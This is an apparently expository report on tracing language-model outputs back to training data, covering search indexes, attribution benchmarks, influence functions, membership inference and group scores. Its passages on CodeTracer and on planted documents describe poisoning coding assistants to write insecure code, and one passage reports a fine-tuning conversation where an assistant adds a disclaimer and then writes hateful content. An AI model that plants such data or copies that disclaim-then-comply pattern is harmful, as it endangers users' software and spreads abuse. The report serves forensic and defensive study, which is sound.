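| Form of the vectors | Bytes per chunk | Total for 11 billion chunks |
|---|---|---|
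| Full precision | 4,096 | 45 TB |
| Half precision, as Guide Labs saved them | 2,048 | 23 TB |
| Compressed codes alone | 64 | 704 GB |
| Finished index | About 73 | 808 GB |

The extra 9 bytes per chunk in the finished index probably hold identifiers that link each code to its chunk. The 808-gigabyte index fits on one ordinary disk but not in the memory of most servers, so the software loads only the clusters that a query needs.

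This takes much less space per token of text than storing gradients, though the comparison is rough because the token counts come from different tokenizers.

| System | What it stores | Training text | Storage | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | One compressed vector per chunk | 1.5 trillion tokens | 808 GB | 0.5 |
| OLMoTrace | The text and a sorted list of every position | 4.6 trillion tokens | Up to 40 TB | Up to 9 |
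| TrackStar | One compressed gradient per passage | 160 billion tokens | 87 TB | 540 |

### Does the search reflect the model?

Guide Labs tested the index with 1,000 chunks taken from it. The search returned the same chunk among its top ten results for 96.8% of them. This shows that clustering and compression lose little accuracy when the right answer is identical to the query. The test didn't measure whether the passages retrieved for a model's output are the ones the model learned from. The queries were training passages, so Steerling-8B didn't need to write anything, and the test apparently skipped the projection as well.

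Even as a test of search, this is easy, because each chunk is searched for with its own vector. The passage closest to a real output is rarely identical to that output, so the compressed search may miss it more often. If the sample is representative, the 3.2% failure rate corresponds to about 350 million chunks that the search can't find this way, though some may be missed only because they have more than ten identical copies.

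A bigger problem is that the vectors in the index come from a separate embedding model, not from Steerling-8B's encoder. Guide Labs' criterion for a meaningful result is that the similarity scores reflect how the model itself represents text, rather than a measure imposed from outside. The company notes that this is guaranteed when the search uses the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions.

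The projection doesn't solve this. Guide Labs trained it to reproduce the embedding model's vector for the same text. If it did so perfectly, the search would return the same passages as running the output through the embedding model directly. Steerling-8B would then affect the result only through the text it wrote, and a person who typed the same text would get the same passages. In practice the projection is imperfect, so some trace of Steerling-8B's own representation probably remains, although the projection's training penalizes it as error.

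A high score from this search might lead a user to expect a much closer match than the passages provide. In the report's main example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling-8B warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The three passages shown all score 0.96. One extract is about the risk of missing a good time to enter the market, another advises taking reasonable risks, and the third describes investing with borrowed money. All three extracts are about investing, but none mentions diversification.

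Guide Labs gives two reasons for accepting a proxy. First, influence functions require inverting an enormous curvature matrix, which the company considers intractable at this scale. Second, Steerling-8B's representations are organised around human-readable concepts, so passages close to an output tend to share its concepts.

TrackStar scored a whole pretraining corpus for a model the same size as Steerling-8B, so "intractable" is too strong. But that corpus was about a ninth the size of Steerling-8B's. At TrackStar's quarter of a megabyte per passage, 11 billion chunks would need about 2.6 petabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the current index. A small company could reasonably decide not to pay for that much storage.

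The second reason is weaker because it concerns Steerling-8B's representations, while the search uses the embedding model's. It may still hold to some extent, since the embedding model also learned to label the same concepts. Guide Labs could meet its own criterion by running Steerling-8B over all the chunks and storing those vectors instead, which would take about a third of the computation needed to train the model on the same text. The results would then accurately reflect which text Steerling-8B represents similarly, though they still wouldn't show influence.

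PRISM, a smaller prototype from Guide Labs, links outputs more closely to training data. During training, PRISM must build its predictions from prototypes, each of which represents a cluster of similar training text. According to the developer, a user can remove a prototype and generate the output again, which directly tests whether the prototype mattered. But linking a prototype to particular passages still requires a search for the nearest ones. One reader pointed out that a prototype might draw on 1,000 sources, and the system would name only the three most similar to it, even if the others together mattered just as much.

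### Testing searches with invented articles

Testing attribution properly requires outputs whose source is known in advance. This is hard with real facts, because they may appear in thousands of places in a model's training data. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem in *DataDignity* by inventing the facts.

They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and ideas that don't exist. They removed near-duplicates and articles whose titles seemed to be real, which left 3,537 articles they call FakeWiki. They then trained nine existing models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, further on these articles. Each article came with five short-answer test questions, which the models never saw in training. A search method had to use the model's response to find the right article.

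The collection also contains altered versions of the articles. Some state the same facts in other words and count as correct sources. Others, called anti-documents, keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. An anti-document about an invented bridge might describe its location and history but leave out the year it opened. A search that matches only by topic would rank it highly for a question about the opening year, although it can't support the answer.

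Li and colleagues tried eleven ordinary text searches and two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison of the model's internal states when it reads an article and the words in its answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained on responses paired with their known sources, with anti-documents among the wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of responses for which each method put a correct source in its top ten, averaged over the nine models.

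| How the question was asked | Best ordinary search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| With key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The first column overstates how well ordinary search would work in practice, because Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven separately for each model and type of question. Someone using a search would have to choose one beforehand. Even with this advantage, ordinary search missed the source for 44% of plain questions in a collection of only a few thousand articles. Dolma 3 has more than a billion documents, and a larger collection contains many more documents that closely resemble the source.

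The two searches based on shared words found the source for less than 1% of responses, about the same as random choice. Both used MinHash, which estimates how much text two documents have in common, and by that measure a short answer has almost nothing in common with a whole article. A keyword search such as BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, would probably have done better, so these results don't show that word matching in general works poorly.

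The question was often more useful for finding the source than the model's answer. On plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, one embedding search found the source for 3.7% of responses when it used only the answer, and for 28.9% when it used the question as well. The improvement makes sense when the answer is just a date or a name, but it also shows a weakness in the test, because a question about an invented bridge leads to the article about that bridge whether or not the model learned anything from it. Searching with the question alone would show how much of the score depends on the model's response.

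Li and colleagues' methods depend less on the model's internals than they might seem to. About 96% of SteerFuse's improvement from combining its two parts came from the text search. For plain questions, ScoringModel did best when it used only the text of the question and answer, reaching the high 70s. Most of its advantage there therefore seems to come from training on known pairs. But when the question's key words were swapped, ScoringModel found more than three times as many sources with internal states as with text. This is good evidence that a model's internals contain information about an answer's source that the wording doesn't reveal.

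ScoringModel would be hard to use on an ordinary corpus, because nobody has a large set of real outputs paired with their true sources. It could be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, since the company could write questions about each document and train a scorer on the model's responses.

The test also defines the right source as the article that the question was written about. It doesn't show that removing the article would change the response. The extra training may also have included the anti-documents, so a model could have learned a wrong answer from one of them. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, not as proof that it caused the answer. They also note that their methods identify a document but not the sentence in it that supports the answer.

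### Searching first, then removing

A search by meaning can lead to causal evidence if someone then removes the documents it finds and tests the model again. Researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas did this with CodeTracer, a tool for finding files that an attacker has planted to make a coding assistant write insecure code. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes how CodeTracer summarises the unsafe behaviour of one harmful piece of code, leaving out details such as variable names. The tool then searches the training files for similar logic, keeps the 500 closest, and has a language model judge whether each contains the same unsafe pattern.

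In tests on more than a million Python files, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted files, and removing the files it identified reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. The tool also avoids OLMoTrace's problem with renamed variables because it compares logic instead of exact text.

The removal result shows that the identified files included those responsible for the attack, but not that every identified file was responsible. The unsafe patterns in the study, such as switching off certificate checks, are also common in ordinary code, so an honest programmer's careless file could look just like an attacker's. Help Net Security points out that a low rate of false positives therefore means little unless the harmless files in the test include plenty of code with the same patterns.

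## Why a single page is hard to hold responsible

CodeTracer's attacks stopped working once the planted files were gone, because little else in the training data produced the same behaviour. But an ordinary fact like the Moon's diameter appears on many pages, and a model trained without one of them would almost certainly still give it correctly.

### When many pages teach the same fact

Suppose ten interchangeable pages state a fact, and a model trained on m of them gives the fact correctly with probability 1 − 0.5^m. Each extra page halves the remaining chance of a mistake. With all ten pages, the probability is about 0.999. Without one of them, it is about 0.998, so the leave-one-out effect of that page is about 0.001. Without any of them, it is zero, so the ten pages together account for 0.999, but their separate leave-one-out effects add up to only about 0.01.

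The Shapley value, which averages a page's contribution over every order of arrival, gives each page about a hundred times as much credit as leave-one-out does. The first page to arrive adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds 0.001. Every page is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so each gets a tenth of the total, or about 0.1, compared with 0.001 under leave-one-out.

| Pages that state the fact | Probability of a correct answer | Leave-one-out effect of one page | Shapley share of one page |
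|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

As with whole sources, the equal split is suited to dividing a payment, and the leave-one-out effect to deciding what to delete. Deleting a page with a share of 0.1 wouldn't necessarily lower the probability by 0.1, and the model may have learned something from a page even if its leave-one-out effect is only 0.001.

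The equal split was easy to calculate here only because the pages were interchangeable. Normally, every combination of documents needs its own trained model, so ten documents require 1,024 models and thirty require more than a billion. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that the general problem is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that have no known fast solution.

Redundancy also makes the pages harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up programming function always returns. They varied how many differently worded documents taught each of 50 facts, then checked what share of a fact's documents each attribution method ranked at the top. Going from 1 document per fact to 50 cut TRAK's score from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's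 from 0.70 to 0.45. Random guessing would score 0.02 in both cases, so the larger collection doesn't explain the drop. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual function names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the methods add up a document's tokens. Only a few tokens in each document state the fact. The usual gradient for a token the model predicts with probability p includes a factor of 1 − p, so at 99% confidence the gradient is almost zero and the rest of the document outweighs it. They removed the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one hard test, with 50 documents per fact and as many decoys, this raised the score of plain gradient products from 0.01 to 1.00.

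So better methods can find all fifty documents, at least after fine-tuning on a few thousand. But if the model would have learned the fact without any one of the fifty, no single document is responsible for it, even if the ranking is perfect.

### One document among billions

Ley and colleagues argue that the effect of a single document may be ill-defined. When a corpus has billions of documents, removing one is unlikely to cause a statistically significant change in the model. They add that good training methods should behave this way. A learning algorithm is stable if its results barely change when one example is missing, and researchers have linked stability to good performance on new data. Differential privacy guarantees this kind of stability by limiting how much any one person's record can change the probability of any result. If a developer trained a model with a strong guarantee of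 this kind, a large effect from removing one record would mean that the guarantee had failed.

"Ill-defined" seems too strong, because the leave-one-out effect is an average over training runs, and even a tiny average is a number. The effect also isn't tiny for every output. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a document once changes a model's predictions of that document. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model, with thousands of new documents swapped in. They then compared the result with the model Ai2 had released from its own run of that stage, whose training text differed only in those places. For documents the model saw once, the log probability rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than for similar held-out documents, which makes each token about 2% more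 likely. The average is clear, but the standard deviation was 0.0309, so for any one document the variation is larger than the typical effect.

A single page is harder to hold responsible for outputs that don't copy it, because its effect has to be distinguished from the differences between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) shows that changing only the order of the training data changes the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK.

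Suppose the probability a model assigns to the fact varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing one of the ten pages lowers it by 0.001. To measure that drop with a standard error of half its size, a laboratory would need about 3,200 runs with the page and 3,200 without. If each run cost $2.75 million, as Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model did, the total would be about $17.6 billion. A single pair of runs would be enough to detect the effect of removing all ten pages.

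In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. Earlier researchers had concluded that influence functions can't predict leave-one-out effects, because the predictions hardly correlated with the results of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs.

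Their approach also catches effects that an average would miss. Suppose that without a certain page, every run gives an answer a probability of 0.5, and that with the page, half of the runs give it 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, so the leave-one-out effect is zero, even though the page greatly affects whichever model the developer releases. In their tests on two small networks, the groups of examples that most changed the average were mostly different from those that most changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for one network and 11% for the other.

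Attribution is harder for language models than for the tiny concrete network. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a direct test on GPT-2 small, trained on 1,024 pieces of text. Measuring the effect of removing 50 of them, one at a time, took 2,550 training runs. The better of two influence methods ranked the removals, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. That is a real signal, but each piece was about 0.1% of the data, whereas a document in Dolma 3 is one of 1.26 billion.

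### Facts and procedures

Some answers don't depend on any particular page. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical reasoning. They gave 40 questions of each kind to each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, and linear equations, and each model could solve at least 80% of problems of the types it was given. The researchers then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, each 512 tokens long, for their influence on every answer and its working.

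They searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The sample contained relevant sums, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, it included documents with a needed step, such as 5 + 4 = 9, but these ranked below the top 500. The top documents more often showed how to do that kind of problem. One worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For the slope questions, a formula or piece of code for calculating slopes was in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question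 also tended to influence the others, while most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap.

Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts. The total influence also varied less from one reasoning question to the next. But with the larger model, influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top documents than influence on facts, so these results don't show that it is spread more evenly over the corpus. Ruis and colleagues say the greater concentration could be noise, and for the question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question. They also suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it. That would fit the results for the question about the tallest mountain, where the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 all gave the answer.

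The top 50 documents also came from different sources for factual and reasoning questions. For factual questions, a collection of mathematics and trivia appeared 27 times as often as in a random sample for the smaller model and 16 times as often for the larger one, while Wikipedia appeared 5 and 6 times as often. For reasoning, the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared 50 and 62 times as often, and the mathematics and trivia collection 24 and 21 times. These figures are relative to each source's share of the corpus, so a source with 0.1% of the text and a multiplier of 50 would supply only 5% of the top documents. Code was also unusually common among the documents that made correct working less likely, so the result doesn't show that adding code always helps.

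The study covers only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, so the models could in principle have learned their arithmetic from rare pages that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because sums with small numbers are common and the top documents were highly relevant. If they are right, naming a single page as the source of a model's ability to do a sum is mostly pointless. "Worked examples of arithmetic" would be a better answer, although it names a group rather than a page.

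### When one page does matter

The case against naming pages has exceptions. If only one page states a fact, no other page shares the credit, and the formula at the start of this section gives that page a leave-one-out effect and a Shapley share of 0.5 each. Obscure facts probably often appear on only one page. Ruis and colleagues also found that the most influential documents for factual questions were more specific to the question. A pest-control company's page explaining that housefly larvae are called maggots ranked sixth for a question about that fact and never reached the top ten for any other question.

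Memorised text is another exception, and repeated copies can strengthen the case for naming the document. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect on the log probability of a paper's text was roughly proportional to the number of copies, rising from 0.0232 per token for one copy to 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. At that rate, removing one of eight copies would remove about an eighth of the effect, whereas in the redundancy example the eighth page adds almost nothing. The effect must eventually level off, because a probability can't exceed 1, but it hadn't by 32 copies.

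Experiments in 2025 showed that a few hundred planted documents can implant a behaviour in a model, even when they make up a tiny fraction of its training data.

Naming only the source would hide all of these. Someone who learned that a planted behaviour came from Common Crawl would have more than 3 billion documents to search, and the source's average effect would look normal.

### From a score to a web page

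Even when one document clearly matters, an analyst still has to trace its score to a page that somebody can read, correct or delete, and copies make this difficult. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, so web crawls collect the same text from other websites. Deleting the Wikipedia source from a corpus therefore leaves some of Wikipedia's text behind. Software that removes only identical documents will keep both the original article and a mirror site's copy if the copy has different menus or is an older version.

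Researchers have to deal with copies before they calculate any scores. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) removed repeated documents from Dolma 3 so that one document couldn't take up several places in a ranking. They also left Wikipedia and arXiv out of their topic-and-format groups, but any copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites would still be in those groups. Banaei and colleagues wanted documents that OLMo 2 had not been trained on, so they compared their candidates with 8.3 tebibytes of its training data. They discarded 156 documents that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it, and warn that paraphrases and shorter overlaps may remain.

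Attribution methods often don't score whole pages. The "documents" in the study by Ruis and colleagues are 512-token extracts, a length they chose because longer ones tend to cover several topics. OLMo 2 trains on blocks of 4,096 tokens, which can contain the end of one page and the start of another. An average academic PDF in Dolma 3 has 9,600 tokens and would take up at least three such blocks. A system that scores blocks has to divide each block's score between the pages in it, then combine the scores for pages that run across several blocks.

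To trace a chunk back to its page, whoever builds the index has to store the chunk with an identifier for the document, its position in the document, the web address, and the date of the crawl. Recording these at the start is much easier than reconstructing them later, because many pages contain the same sentences and a search for the text may lead to the wrong page.

The date matters because pages change. A link shows the page as it is today, and the sentence the model learned from may be gone. Banaei and colleagues included edited versions of Wikipedia pages that OLMo 2 had already trained on, and in some of them more than 75% of the words were new. A reader who follows a link to such a page could wrongly conclude that the attribution was a mistake, or that someone had already corrected the error. An attribution should therefore include both the link and the text as it appeared in the corpus.

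### Behaviour learned after pretraining

Some behaviour comes from later training rather than from web pages. After pretraining, developers train their models on example conversations and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards.

*LoRIF* reports that two gradient methods independently ranked the same fine-tuning conversation as the most influential on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's answers to many sensitive questions. In that conversation, a user asks for a hateful monologue and presents it as fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes it. The questions were about other topics, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse or a case of legal negligence, and a similarity search didn't return the conversation. One plausible explanation in the paper is that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply.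 Nobody retrained the model without the conversation, so the evidence is suggestive but doesn't prove that the conversation influenced the answers. Still, an analyst who searched only the pretraining corpus would have missed it and might have blamed a web page.

Attribution is even harder in reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a learner affects the data it sees next, removing one example can also change everything that comes after it. The leave-one-out formula assumes a fixed set of documents, which reinforcement learning doesn't have.

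Later training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier from web pages, though. Banaei and colleagues applied Ai2's full post-training recipe to both of their models, and 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained. A finished model's answer can therefore depend on both a web page and a fine-tuning conversation, and an investigator should check both kinds of data before attributing the answer to either.

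### When the corpus is secret

Without the corpus, outsiders can't rank its documents, even if the developer publishes the model's weights. But they can sometimes test whether the developer trained the model on a text they already have, such as their own article. Researchers call this membership inference. The usual clue is that training on a text slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it.

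Tests of whether a model was trained on a text are poor at judging single documents. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work in which tests of individual texts did barely better than chance on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. It gives two reasons: the models were trained on a huge corpus for only about one pass, and near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as being in the corpus. If a developer trained on another site's copy of an article, it is hard to say what the right result for the original would be.

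The experiment by Banaei and colleagues is much better evidence than most because a coin flip decided which document in each of 7,814 matched pairs went into training. Many earlier tests compared older texts with newer ones, so a method could do well by recognising differences in topic or style. With matched pairs, methods that used only the model did little better than guessing. The best of them scored a random training document above a random outside one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

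It is easier to tell whether a model trained on a document if you have a second model that didn't, because the second model shows how surprising the text would otherwise be. Banaei and colleagues had an almost perfect one in Ai2's original run. Even so, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents outside the training data, their main test detected only 3.8% of the documents used in training, and a refined version detected 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the tested documents were really in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged by the main test would be false positives.

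Training on a collection is far easier to detect than training on a single document, because each document's effect, though small, usually points the same way. The matched pairs came out in the right order 85.4% of the time. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Model used for comparison | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|
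| The same run without the inserted documents | 13 |
| A run of the same recipe with the data in a different order | 14 |
| The published model from before that stage of training | 87 |

Some single documents are also detectable. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. The test detected about 6% of papers the model was trained on once, 41% of those it was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times. These figures rest on only about 100 pairs for each number of repeats. So a widely copied article may be easy to detect even when no single copy has much effect.

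These results are close to a best case for an outsider. The tests need the probability that the model gives to each token, which the company behind a closed model may not reveal. They also work best with a comparison model trained on nearly the same data, which outsiders usually can't train if the data is secret.

The choice of comparison documents is just as important, because training on some papers makes a model better at predicting similar ones. In the experiment, arXiv papers that the model had never seen gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that arXiv papers gained from being in the training data. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated text could appear to show that a developer had trained on them when it had only trained on similar articles. Testing a larger collection wouldn't help, since every article would have the same bias. The publisher needs comparable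 articles that could not have been in the training data, such as finished pieces that it never released.

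## Adding document scores up into groups

A collection of documents usually has a clearer effect on a model than any single document, so an analyst may want a score for the whole collection. Influence functions make this easy because the analyst can add up the scores of the individual documents. The sum can rank groups well, but it is often a poor estimate of how much removing a group from the training data would change the model.

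### Why the scores add up, and when the sum misleads

An influence score combines the query's gradient, q, the inverse of the curvature matrix, H, and the document's gradient, d. Only d differs from one document to the next, so for two documents:

q · H⁻¹(d₁ + d₂) = q · H⁻¹d₁ + q · H⁻¹d₂

Someone who has scored a corpus once can therefore total the scores by source, topic or author without running the model again. However, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the scores are not additive when an analyst asks how much worse the model would predict a group of documents if they were removed from training, because the query then changes with the group.

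The formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing each document's weight, then scales that effect up proportionally to estimate the effect of removing the document entirely. This is reasonable for one document among billions, but it can fail badly for a group.

Suppose only eleven documents in a large corpus affect one parameter of a model, all with equal weight. Ten are identical and pull the parameter towards 11, and the other pulls it towards 0, so the parameter settles at the average, 10.

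| Documents removed | Actual change in the parameter | Change predicted by adding scores |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| All ten | 10 | 0.9 |

The prediction is nearly right for one document and eleven times too small for all ten. Most of the curvature comes from the ten documents. Once they are removed, almost nothing limits how far the parameter moves, but the formula still uses the original curvature. It therefore underestimates the effect of removing redundant pages even when an analyst puts all of them in one group.

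Koh and colleagues checked how often this matters by retraining simple models with one group of examples left out at a time. They used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of features, on five datasets that included hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and tried to make the formula fail by choosing examples that would act together. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, as in the example.

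This is good evidence that summed scores can rank groups, at least for simple models, but it isn't a guarantee. Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs, and they couldn't fully explain why the predictions were so much better on real data.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction for what the simple sum ignores. If Δ is the change in the parameters that the sum predicts when a group is removed, the correction is:

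p/(1 − p) × (H⁻¹H_G − I)Δ

Here p is the group's share of the training data, H is the average curvature over all the data, H_G is the average curvature over the group, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged. If the group has the same curvature as the rest of the data, the bracket is zero and so is the correction. The correction is large when the group supplies most of the evidence on some point. In the example with eleven documents, the correction raises the prediction from 0.9 to about 1.7, which is better but still far from 10.

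On images of handwritten digits, again with logistic regression, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when Basu and colleagues removed half the data. It barely helped with a small neural network. Both the corrected and uncorrected scores underestimated the real effects there, and neither correlated significantly with them.

That result is discouraging for language models, but it comes from one tiny network. MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a fine-tuned language model also came from adding scores, so sums can work for small groups if the document scores are accurate. Scores that are practical to compute for a pretraining corpus are much less accurate.

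### One gradient for each group

Adding up document scores still requires a gradient for every document. Ley and colleagues' framework, Generalized Group Data Attribution, avoids this by running a whole group through the model and computing one gradient for the combined loss. For a plain influence function, this gives the same group score as adding up the document scores, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

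A graphics processor can compute the gradient of a batch in about the time it takes for one example, so the speedup grows with group size until a group no longer fits in one batch. In the experiments, grouping made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting. For instance, scoring a dataset of handwritten digits with TracIn took 311 seconds one example at a time and 6.6 seconds in groups of 1,024.

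Computing scores only for whole groups doesn't give the scores of single documents. An analyst who wants to try a different grouping must then start again, whereas with document scores they could regroup the corpus in a minute. Some methods also lose accuracy because they estimate the curvature from the gradients, and using one gradient per group changes that estimate. The change is small only if the gradients within each group point in similar directions.

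That makes the choice of groups important. Ley and colleagues compared four ways to form them:

- at random
- by clustering the raw data
- by clustering the model's internal representations of the data
- by clustering gradients at the model's last hidden layer, so that each group contains examples with similar effects on training

Clustering by gradients worked best throughout. In the top-scoring random groups of 64 examples, about half the examples had positive individual scores and half had negative ones. The top group from gradient clustering contained only examples with positive scores. A developer who kept or removed a random group would be keeping or removing helpful and harmful examples together.

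Group scores worked well for pruning, which means discarding the least useful data. In one test, Ley and colleagues used TracIn to remove 75% of the training examples for QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, then retrained BERT, a small language model, on the rest. It got 83.3% right after they pruned whole groups and 46.4% after they pruned single examples, which is worse than guessing. The size of this gap depends as much on TracIn as on grouping, since with another influence method the figures were 82.7% and 75.2%. The comparison also leaves out random pruning, so pruning by group may have done better partly because it was closer to random selection.

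The results were different for finding wrong labels on the same dataset. Ley and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training examples, then measured how quickly they would find them by checking the lowest scores first. Checking in random order would give a result of 0.5.

| Examples per group | Detection of wrong labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 2,207 seconds |
| 4 | 0.695 | 493 seconds |
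| 16 | 0.684 | 187 seconds |
| 64 | 0.605 | 145 seconds |
| 256 | 0.508 | 135 seconds |

Using groups of 16 was almost 12 times faster than using single examples and slightly more accurate. Increasing the group size from 16 to 256 saved only another 52 seconds and made the results useless, probably because wrong labels were scattered at random, so a large group's score depended mostly on its correctly labelled members. On a set of small photographs, however, TracIn's result stayed between 0.700 and 0.707 at every group size.

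These experiments show that a group can be too big for one purpose and fine for another on the same data. They used at most 60,000 training examples, so how the method would behave on billions of documents is untested.

### Mapping social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin and colleagues applied group scores to a full pretraining corpus. They asked which parts of Dolma 3 support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and whether the same parts support scientific reasoning.

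They judged the scores of single documents too noisy to answer this. Earlier research had found that such scores can change with the choice of approximation, miss interactions between documents and behave inconsistently across tasks. Averaging thousands of scores reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove errors shared by a whole group or restore interactions that the document scores left out.

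Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 topic-and-format groups, for a total of 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. Seventeen groups had fewer than 10,000 documents. Sampling in proportion to the corpus would have left 426 groups below that number, because the groups vary so much in size.

They scored every sampled document with TrackStar, run through the Bergson library, against four benchmarks:

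| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Reasoning about everyday social situations | 10,000 |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning about science | 1,172 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Knowledge of social science | 3,077 |
| MMLU STEM | Knowledge of science, technology and mathematics | 3,018 |

A group's score on a benchmark was the average over its sampled documents and all the benchmark's questions. Each score was then converted to the number of standard deviations above or below the average group. This makes scores comparable across benchmarks, but a group with a slightly negative score could still have documents that help a little, only less than the average group's.

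SocialIQA's scores across the 576 groups had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which were much more similar to one another. The highest-scoring format was technical documentation for those three and customer support for SocialIQA. SocialIQA's 20 highest-scoring groups were split evenly between conversational or personal writing and documentation-like text. News articles scored below average on all four benchmarks.

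The paper gives the correlations among the other three benchmarks as 0.53 to 0.86 in one place and 0.76 to 0.86 in another. The wider range is probably right, because the paper also reports that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them, and the narrower range would require a difference of at least 0.67. With either range, SocialIQA correlates less with the other three than they do with each other.

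One group dominates the result. Pages that the classifiers labelled as customer support about literature, mostly short questions and answers for book clubs, scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below average for MMLU Social Sciences, 5.8 below for MMLU STEM and 1.9 below for ARC-Challenge. Only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that Matlin and colleagues sorted belong to this group.

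The analysis counts all 576 groups equally, so even a group that small can have this much weight. Customer support's average score for SocialIQA across the 24 topics is 1.07, and the literature pages supply about 0.67 of that. Without this group, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks would rise from between 0.06 and 0.22 to roughly 0.35, so it would still look different from the others, but less so.

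Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns against treating the findings as a simple recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning. The format scores support this caution, since creative writing, which most people would picture as literature, scored close to average.

The study also doesn't measure what Wikipedia, arXiv or the code and mathematics collections contribute. Its groups leave these sources out because WebOrganizer's categories are designed for web pages. The missing sources make up about 13% of the unique documents and include some of the most obvious places to look for knowledge of science.

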